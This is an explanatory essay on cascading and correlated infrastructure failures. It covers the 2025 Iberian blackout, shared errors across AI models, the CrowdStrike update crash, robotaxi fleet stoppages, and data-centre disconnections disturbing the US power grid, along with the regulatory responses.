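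Spain was poorly equipped to control the voltage. Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, were producing about 70% of its electricity. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Only ten conventional power stations were regulating voltage, few of them in the south-west, and some absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator had asked for.

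Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage on the grid oscillated during two separate periods. To calm the oscillations, the Spanish operator reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but each measure also raised the voltage.

The final sequence comes from ENTSO-E's panel and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's 472-page report:

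| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, so they absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
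| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Each disconnection raised the voltage by removing a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and by reducing the load on the lines. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) notes that the Granada equipment had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power just before it disconnected. The 400-kilovolt grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. But the relays, which disconnect equipment automatically, often measure voltage inside a plant, where it can be higher. The panel also found that many plants had relay settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid.

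The failure soon spread beyond electricity. Euronews (2026) reported that internet and telephone connections went down and trains stopped. AlphaGalileo's *When the lights went out* reports that hospitals switched to emergency generators and that the blackout caused deaths. Operators began restarting hydropower plants at 12:44, according to Balkan Green Energy News. They had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00, between 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

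Bialek and the UK Energy Research Centre's (UKERC) *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) both reject the common view that renewable energy was to blame. Wind and solar plants can regulate voltage, and in Portugal they do, but Spain hadn't required it. According to UKERC, the Spanish operator had spotted the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step even with much more inertia, the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide. This undercuts the popular theory that the grid needed more of those generators. Bialek does fault Spain for adding renewables faster than it adapted the controls around them, which seems fair.

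AI caused neither blackout. In 2003, a conventional program failed without alerting anyone. None of the causes the panel listed for the 2025 blackout involved AI, and much of the equipment that made it worse was operating as configured.

### What stops a cascade, and what it costs

Spare capacity lowers m directly. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the 2025 cascade. Customers would have to pay for the extra equipment, which is rarely used. Existing wind and solar plants could provide some of the reserve cheaply, although a plant running at full output would have to generate slightly less to make room for it. Reserves also have to respond in time. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand.

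Automatic disconnection is fast, but it can either stop a cascade or make it worse. A relay protects a power plant from damage by disconnecting it from the grid, which may badly need its power. If engineers set the relay to wait longer, the plant can stay connected through a brief surge but is more likely to be damaged.

Grids can also automatically disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. This harms the customers who lose power, but it can prevent a much larger blackout. Investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about a fortieth of what the region eventually lost, might have averted it. Spain and Portugal shed load in 2025, and the schemes worked as designed. But they were designed for a shortage of generation, and Bialek points out that disconnecting customers tended to push the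 voltage even higher.

Albustami and Taha propose a tool to warn operators earlier by estimating whether the next event would make relays disconnect plants before the voltage controls could respond. In simulations, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection before those controls could respond, but they tested it only on model grids, one of which they built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism. A real operator would also need the relay settings of private plants, which it may not have.

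Islanding means separating part of a grid from the rest so that a failure can't spread between them. On 24 July 2021 the Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the system suffered no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. In 2025 separation kept the power on elsewhere in Europe, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reported, but it couldn't prevent a blackout in Spain and Portugal. An islanded section loses its neighbours' support when it may need it, and it keeps running only if it can balance its own supply and demand.

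Manual operation needs trained staff, regular practice and equipment that still has a manual control. It works well when a failure develops slowly. In the town, if the tank still holds hours of water, an operator has time to drive to a pump and start it. FirstEnergy's operators had enough time but lacked the information they needed. In Spain, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, according to the panel's report as cited by Albustami and Taha.

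If all other protections fail, operators have to restart the grid from a complete shutdown. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with black-start units, often hydropower plants, that can start without it. They then connect customers and other stations a few at a time. In 2025 several black-start attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communications also failed at some generators and local network companies, which slowed the restoration.

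The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public networks. Companies would have to pay for batteries, drills and standby plants to prepare for a blackout that may never happen. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

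## Why many copies of a system fail at the same time

In a correlated failure, systems fail together because they share a component or react the same way to the same event. One system's failure doesn't cause another's, as it does in a cascade. If one of the 1,000 clinics had repaired its copy of the scheduling program, the other 999 would still have closed.

The distinction matters most for backups. Suppose a hospital has a second server that takes over when the first one crashes, and each crashes on one day in 100. If the crashes are unrelated, both servers are down on one day in 10,000. If both run the same software and the same bug crashes both, they are down together on one day in 100, so the second server prevents no outages. This corresponds to r = 1 in the clinics' variance formula.

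Copies of a system can come to share a weakness in several ways:

- One model behind many products: companies build different products on the same AI model, so a customer who switches products may meet the same error again.
- Similar training data: separate companies train separate models, but on much the same text, and the models learn the same mistakes.
- One supplier's update: a supplier sends a faulty file to all its customers at once. Automated maintenance can take down a cloud service's customers in the same way.
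- Identical reactions to an unusual event: every copy works as designed, but the design copes badly when all of them meet the same event. Trading programs that all sell on the same signal are a financial example.

### Shared models and shared training data

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to systems that share only some components, such as a dataset, and proposed that these systems tend to fail the same people.

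Buying from a different company would help if its model made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, do this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Including correct answers would have been misleading, because two good models agree mostly by being right.

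| Source of questions | Models | Multiple-choice questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 pairings. Their departures from human ratings were correlated too.

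Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. They also found more of this agreement among more accurate models, even after controlling for these factors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing. Neither company has announced a link between the two models.

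Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measurements like these depend on the baseline. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each still scores 80%, but both are wrong on 8% of questions. The extra overlap comes entirely from the hard questions, not from a fault the models share.

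When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in the baseline for the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that every model makes looks like a hard question. For this reason, they don't conclude that the models are diverse. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

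Two models may fail on the same cases because they share training data or because the cases are hard. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for monoculture, but the distinction matters less to a hospital that needs a backup, since it will have no help on those cases either way. The cause does affect the remedy, because switching to a new supplier may fix mistakes that come from shared training data but won't make the hard cases easier.

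Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied whether shared errors spread to people. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from measuring every forecast against the same outcome, since even three strangers who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

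Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but after allowing for the forecasts' general movement towards the truth, he found no clear influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. People with less expertise might rely on the models more.

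### When everyone picks the better algorithm

A shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing has gone wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple model of hiring in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared, more accurate algorithm. Human evaluators make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

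Take three candidates who are worth 200, 100 and 0 to an employer. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let the factor be 2 for humans and 2.2 for the algorithm. A human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Adding up all the possible rankings gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

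| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and average 123.9. They would have averaged 124.1 if both had kept their human evaluators, because a second human may spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked, while a second look at the same ranking adds nothing. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when both use humans.

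Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem says that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. One is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The other is that a fresh ranking beats the second name on the old one. In symbols, let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates whom π ranks first and second, with σ₁ defined likewise. Then the condition is

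E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. Sharing a ranking makes no difference in another standard model, Plackett–Luce, and it helps in one example with 15 candidates.

The loss is usually small in the worked cases. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with three firms, the average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in one with two firms, total quality falls by about 4%. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example above, raising its factor from 2.2 to 2.3 lifts the shared average to 125.0, which is better than the humans' result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

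Raghavan has since defended monoculture against several other objections. The best known is that anyone the shared algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the employers use, though different algorithms would exclude different people. They also reject the objections that monoculture gives applicants too little control over their prospects or too much scope to game the system, because these considerations can count for monoculture as well as against it.

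They accept that a variety of algorithms draws on more information and is more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. In response, they propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines all the others, though they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

The reply about exclusion works when the number of jobs is fixed, but it is weaker for loans, because a bank can refuse everyone below a cut-off score. Hedden and Raghavan concede that more people would be excluded if every firm applied the same fixed threshold to the same scores. Kim and colleagues' simulation doesn't contradict this, since it counted interviews rather than jobs. An ensemble is also a poor solution for infrastructure, because everyone would depend on one package and a bad update could stop them all.

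### One supplier's update: CrowdStrike in July 2024

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the update that forced Mass General Brigham to cancel operations failed because it required 21 input values and CrowdStrike's sensor software supplied only 20.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Between new versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new threats. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

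This did no damage for months because the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing item. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a new version of the file, Channel File 291, with a rule that required the sensor to read that item. The sensor read past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error brings down the whole machine. That part also loads early at start-up, so restarting a computer could crash it again.

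CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test on the new type of rule, and then released several such rules to customers without trouble. But the test cases and those first rules all had a wildcard in the 21st position, so none of them tested whether the sensor supplied a 21st item. A separate program checked the new file, but it was written on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 items.

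Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. It disrupted travel and commerce worldwide, according to SANS (2024), a security training organisation. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, though Delta was seeking damages at the time and had reason to estimate high. Customers got many machines running again within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

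### Identical reactions: robotaxis that stop together

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Waymo had more than 800 driverless taxis in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). As the traffic lights failed, some of the taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of junctions and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

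Waymo's cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company told Reuters that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). But the requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike", and slow replies added to the congestion.

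Such a queue can form quickly. In an invented example, 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute in total, and the remote staff can answer 20 a minute. If a power cut makes each car ask four times an hour, about 53 requests arrive every minute. After three minutes roughly 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait about five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

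The event combined a cascade with a correlated failure. The power cut disabled the traffic lights, and the cars then all reacted the same way and overloaded the staff they shared. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. This is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, though Waymo had an obvious interest in saying so. According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo directed its cars to pull over, brought them back to depots in phases and announced a fleet-wide software update to alert cars to power cuts.

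On 1 April 2026, police in Wuhan, China, said that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis had halted because of a "system malfunction", which they did not explain. No injuries were reported. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxis were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

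In July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco idled in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the city after cars stopped on flooded streets. It had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May, after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*). Another drove into a flooded road in Atlanta after the software fix.

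Copies can also make the same dangerous move instead of stopping. Because they share the fault, the whole fleet may have to leave the freeway, which is not necessary when one human driver misreads a road closure. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city, although it said that its recent encounters with construction zones in California had caused no injuries or collisions, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). By the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

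### Remedies and what they cost

Staged release is the easiest way to protect against a bad update. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups, and pauses at each stage to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. If the first group contains 1% of machines, a fault that shows up immediately reaches only that 1%. However, staging delays the update for the other machines, which matters for security software because attackers can use the time.

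Staged release does little to stop cars from reacting identically to an event such as a power outage, because a fleet can run the same well-tested software for months before the outage happens. An operator can rehearse events that affect every car at once and keep extra remote staff ready. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup for remote operations. One advantage of a uniform fleet is that a single correction can repair every car, though an error in that correction would also reach every car.

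Developers can also train models to make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The simplest method is to train each on separate data. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a particular case wrong, three models trained on independent samples have a 0.1% chance of all getting it wrong, but they need three times as much data. The paper proves that some increase is unavoidable in the worst case, where reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). If a small group of people is missing from the data, every model may get their cases wrong.

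Using several suppliers protects against faults in any one supplier's product, but the alternatives may be worse than the market leader. In the example of the 1,000 clinics, a program fails either at every clinic that uses it or at none. The best program fails on 1% of days and each of its competitors on 2%. As before, the region's hospitals can take the patients of 50 closed clinics.

| Programs in use | Average closures a day | Average closures a day beyond what hospitals can absorb |
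|---|---|---|
| The best one everywhere | 10 | 9.5 |
| The best one and one competitor, 500 clinics each | 15 | 13.5 |
| Twenty competitors, 50 clinics each | 20 | 3.4 |

Adding one weaker competitor makes things worse on average, because 500 clinics closing at once still overwhelms the hospitals and now happens more often. However, all 1,000 clinics close on the same day much less often. Twenty weaker programs double the number of closures but cut the number that hospitals cannot absorb by almost two-thirds, because the hospitals can cope when any single program fails. These figures assume that the programs fail independently. If several suppliers had built their programs on the same AI model, the clinics would have accepted weaker software and gained less protection than the table suggests.

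## How data centres can disturb the power grid

Many data centres have similar backup power systems with similar settings, so one brief fault on the grid can make dozens of them disconnect at once. Their computers keep running on batteries and diesel generators, but the grid loses a large amount of demand in less than a second, and its operators have to stop the frequency and voltage from rising too far.

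### Why a sudden loss of demand is dangerous

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations must match what customers use, second by second. A mismatch changes the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. Large generators on the same grid spin in step, and their speed sets this frequency. If customers suddenly use less, the surplus power speeds the generators up and the frequency rises. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls.

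The speed of the change depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if the machines hold energy E at frequency f, and supply exceeds demand by ΔP, then

rate of change of frequency = f × ΔP / (2E)

In a hypothetical grid whose spinning machines store 400,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, losing 1,500 MW of demand makes the frequency rise by about 0.11 hertz per second until power stations cut their output. On a grid with a tenth of that energy, it rises ten times as fast. Losing 1,500 MW of generation makes the frequency fall at the same rates. If the frequency rises too far, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, and if too many disconnect, the surplus of power becomes a shortage.

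Frequency is almost the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage also rises when demand disappears, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, as happened in Spain in 2025. Engineers often give voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 means 90%.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Most public information about the event comes from an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. NERC published its findings in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

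Many faults on overhead lines clear up by themselves, for example when a branch falls away. Utilities therefore set circuit breakers to disconnect a line and then try to reconnect it automatically. This line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The short circuit was still there each time, so the voltage nearby kept dipping.

| Time after the first dip | Length of dip | Cause |
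|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 42 milliseconds | The arrester fails |
| 0.5 seconds | 66 milliseconds | Both ends reconnect together |
| 15.9 seconds | 58 milliseconds | One end tries again |
| 21.3 seconds | 50 milliseconds | The other end tries again |
| 76.2 seconds | 66 milliseconds | One end makes its last attempt |
| 81.7 seconds | 59 milliseconds | The other end makes its last attempt |

The utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly, but voltage in the area dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. In the battery type, a battery supplies power at once and returns the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. In the rotary type, a flywheel supplies power until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

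Some data centres also count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid. Bauer (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW disconnected and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres whose own equipment had disconnected them. About 70 sites were involved, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (alchristie, 2026).

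Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage by supplying reactive power. No customer outage followed, and NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. The event was still a warning, because planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for a loss of demand this large. NERC doesn't say how much of the computing was AI, and no AI system initiated the disconnections.

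### A larger loss in July 2026

Another line fault in the same utility's area disconnected about 1,500 MW in February 2025. Mike Bryson of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., told the Journal that he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 MW.

On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the resulting high voltage caused others using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM does not explain why this net drop of about 3,800 MW is smaller than the 4,069 MW the two groups had been using.

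Similar settings explain why so many sites disconnected at once in the first wave, but the second wave was a cascade caused by the first. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 more, and then the losses stopped. PJM's operators cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; NERC's standard allows 30.

PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. However, Bob Marshall, who runs a company with 1.4 million electrical sensors, said that customers in Northern Virginia reported flickering lights and noises from air conditioners and fridges, according to El Balad's *انقطاع كهربائي مفاجئ يهز أكبر شبكة في أمريكا ويعطل مركز بيانات ضخم*, which relayed a CNBC report. His sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

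### Power swings from AI training

AI training can disturb a grid even when every data centre stays connected. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results or save progress, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported in 2024, after training its Llama 3 models, that this could change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

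Suppose 100,000 chips each drop from 1,000 watts to 300 watts during an exchange. Demand falls by 70 MW and jumps back moments later. If this happens every two seconds, demand on the grid swings by 70 MW at 0.5 hertz.

A large grid can easily absorb a single change of that size. A repeated one is more dangerous if it matches a frequency at which the grid tends to swing anyway. Generators in distant regions can swing against each other at roughly 0.1 to 1 hertz, and a load that pushes at the same rate adds energy on every cycle. In the simplest model of resonance, a repeated push moves the system further than a steady push of the same strength by a factor of

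1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

Here r is the frequency of the push divided by the system's natural frequency, and ζ (zeta) measures damping, which is how quickly swings die away. When ζ is 0.05, the factor is about 1.3 for a push at half the natural frequency, 10 at the natural frequency, and about 0.3 at twice the natural frequency.

The steel shaft between a turbine and its generator has natural frequencies too, often between 10 and 50 hertz, at which it twists back and forth. Repeated twisting can crack it. Electrical oscillations damaged a generator shaft at the Mohave power station in Nevada in 1970 and 1971. The cause was an interaction with capacitors on a transmission line, not a data centre, so the case shows only that shafts are vulnerable to such oscillations.

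NERC has cited sudden disconnections and oscillations that arose within seconds, according to MRO's *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements* (2026). Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* lists rapid variation within a minute as one way large loads differ from older industrial ones.

### NERC's alerts

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert on large loads, the second of its three alert levels. Recipients must reply to Level 2 and Level 3 alerts, while Level 1 alerts only give information (Lauby, *NERC Large Load Actions*, 2026). The replies showed that utilities generally had no specific procedures for modelling large loads or testing them before they went into service. Utilities also kept few recordings of how these loads behave during disturbances, according to MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*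 (2026).

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, only the third in its history. It set out seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan, own and operate the grid:

- specify the data they need from data centres, including protection settings and how fast demand can change;
- study at least once a year how close areas with data centres are to instability;
- repeat the relevant studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as AI training;
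- set up a process for testing new sites;
- correct weaknesses on the grid's side so that ordinary faults don't cut off data centres;
- install devices that record how data centres behave during faults;
- set up direct communication with data centres.

NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that companies had to reply by 3 August but would face no penalty for failing to carry out these actions, although MRO, a regional reliability body, described them as mandatory. The action on ordinary faults also has a large gap, because its definition of lost load excludes load that customers disconnect themselves, as happened with all the load lost in July 2024. Under the alert, utilities should work with data centres on staying connected, but only "where possible".

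NERC had to report the August replies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) within 30 days. It doesn't appear to have published a summary.

### Binding standards

Six days before the July 2026 event, FERC ordered NERC, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), to file enforceable standards by the end of the year. The drafts that NERC (2026) opened for comment in August cover connection studies, operating data, protection and the recording of disturbances. They don't set minimum requirements for staying connected through a brief disturbance, known as ride-through. PJM expects NERC to set those in 2027. NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

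The size threshold may exclude many of the sites that caused the problem. NERC's earlier draft for registering data centres started at 20 MW. By October, the proposed standards covered only sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In July 2024, about 70 data centres dropped about 1,500 MW of demand, an average of 21 MW each. Some may share a connection or use more power at other times, so the standards might still cover them. But many sites below the threshold can together cause a very large loss of demand.

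### Ride-through requirements

Regional grid operators have moved faster. Their rules let a data centre use its batteries during a deep dip but require it to return quickly. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compare the main proposals:

| Grid | Time to return to 90% of earlier demand once voltage recovers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 seconds | In effect since August 2026, with some limits phased in by 2028 |
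| PJM | 2 seconds | Proposed in September 2026 |
| MISO, in the central United States | 1 second | Draft |

A site that stayed on diesel for hours after a few short dips would break every one of these rules. Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, separately requires large customers to ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is close to the sequence of July 2024.

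These rules will have less effect on existing data centres. Texas exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed connection agreements before then. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) has a separate category for sites that had begun the connection process before November 2026. All the data centres that disconnected in July 2026 were already running, so a rule that covered only new sites would leave most of that risk in place.

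Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that Texas has proved firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development. That seems premature, since the first sites built to the Texas standard had yet to come online.

### Other fixes, and who pays

Coordination between utilities and data centres may be the cheapest fix. A utility can tell data centres when its breakers will try to reconnect a line, and the data centres can set their counters to tolerate that sequence. Sites that do disconnect can reconnect in stages. If 1,500 MW came back at 50 MW a minute, it would take half an hour, and power stations could adjust their output to match. PJM plans to set limits on these rates in early 2027.

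On-site batteries can smooth the swings in grid demand during training by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. Developers can also limit how quickly the chips' power use changes, or run meaningless calculations during pauses. Limiting the changes may lengthen training, and the extra calculations waste electricity.

Data-centre operators have good reasons for their cautious settings. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, points out that switching to battery power costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers can cost a lot. He says the industry chose these settings when it was too small to affect the grid, then copied its designs from site to site. Some existing equipment can't ride through a deep dip, and replacing it could take years. He still thinks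 data centres should drop the counting schemes, and he wants utilities to publish their reconnection sequences in return.

His argument is persuasive because a data centre suffers all the harm from a crashed computer but only a small part of the harm from an unstable grid. Each operator's choice makes sense for that operator, so voluntary change is likely to be slow. Wind and solar plants had the same problem, and mandatory standards eventually replaced the voluntary guidance for them.

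Ride-through rules make data centre owners pay for new equipment inside their facilities. It is less clear who pays for equipment on the utility's side. According to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*, PJM's board says large electricity users should pay the costs they cause, but PJM can't assign retail costs to individual data centres and needs the states to act. If they don't, other customers could pay part of the cost.

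### The slower problem of total demand

Data centres also increase a region's total electricity demand. NERC forecasts that US summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of new data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). This growth can leave a grid short of power for hours on a hot day, and the remedy is more generation or less use. The disconnection of data centres during a fault is a separate problem that calls for better ride-through.

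When data centres switch to their backup generators at a grid operator's request, they can relieve a power shortage, but switching without warning can create a surplus. In July 2026, an unannounced switch left operators with nearly 4,000 MW of excess power. In October 2026, warm weather coincided with maintenance outages in PJM's area, and a federal emergency order let PJM call on backup generation as a last resort, as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reported.

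## What goes wrong when software runs and repairs infrastructure

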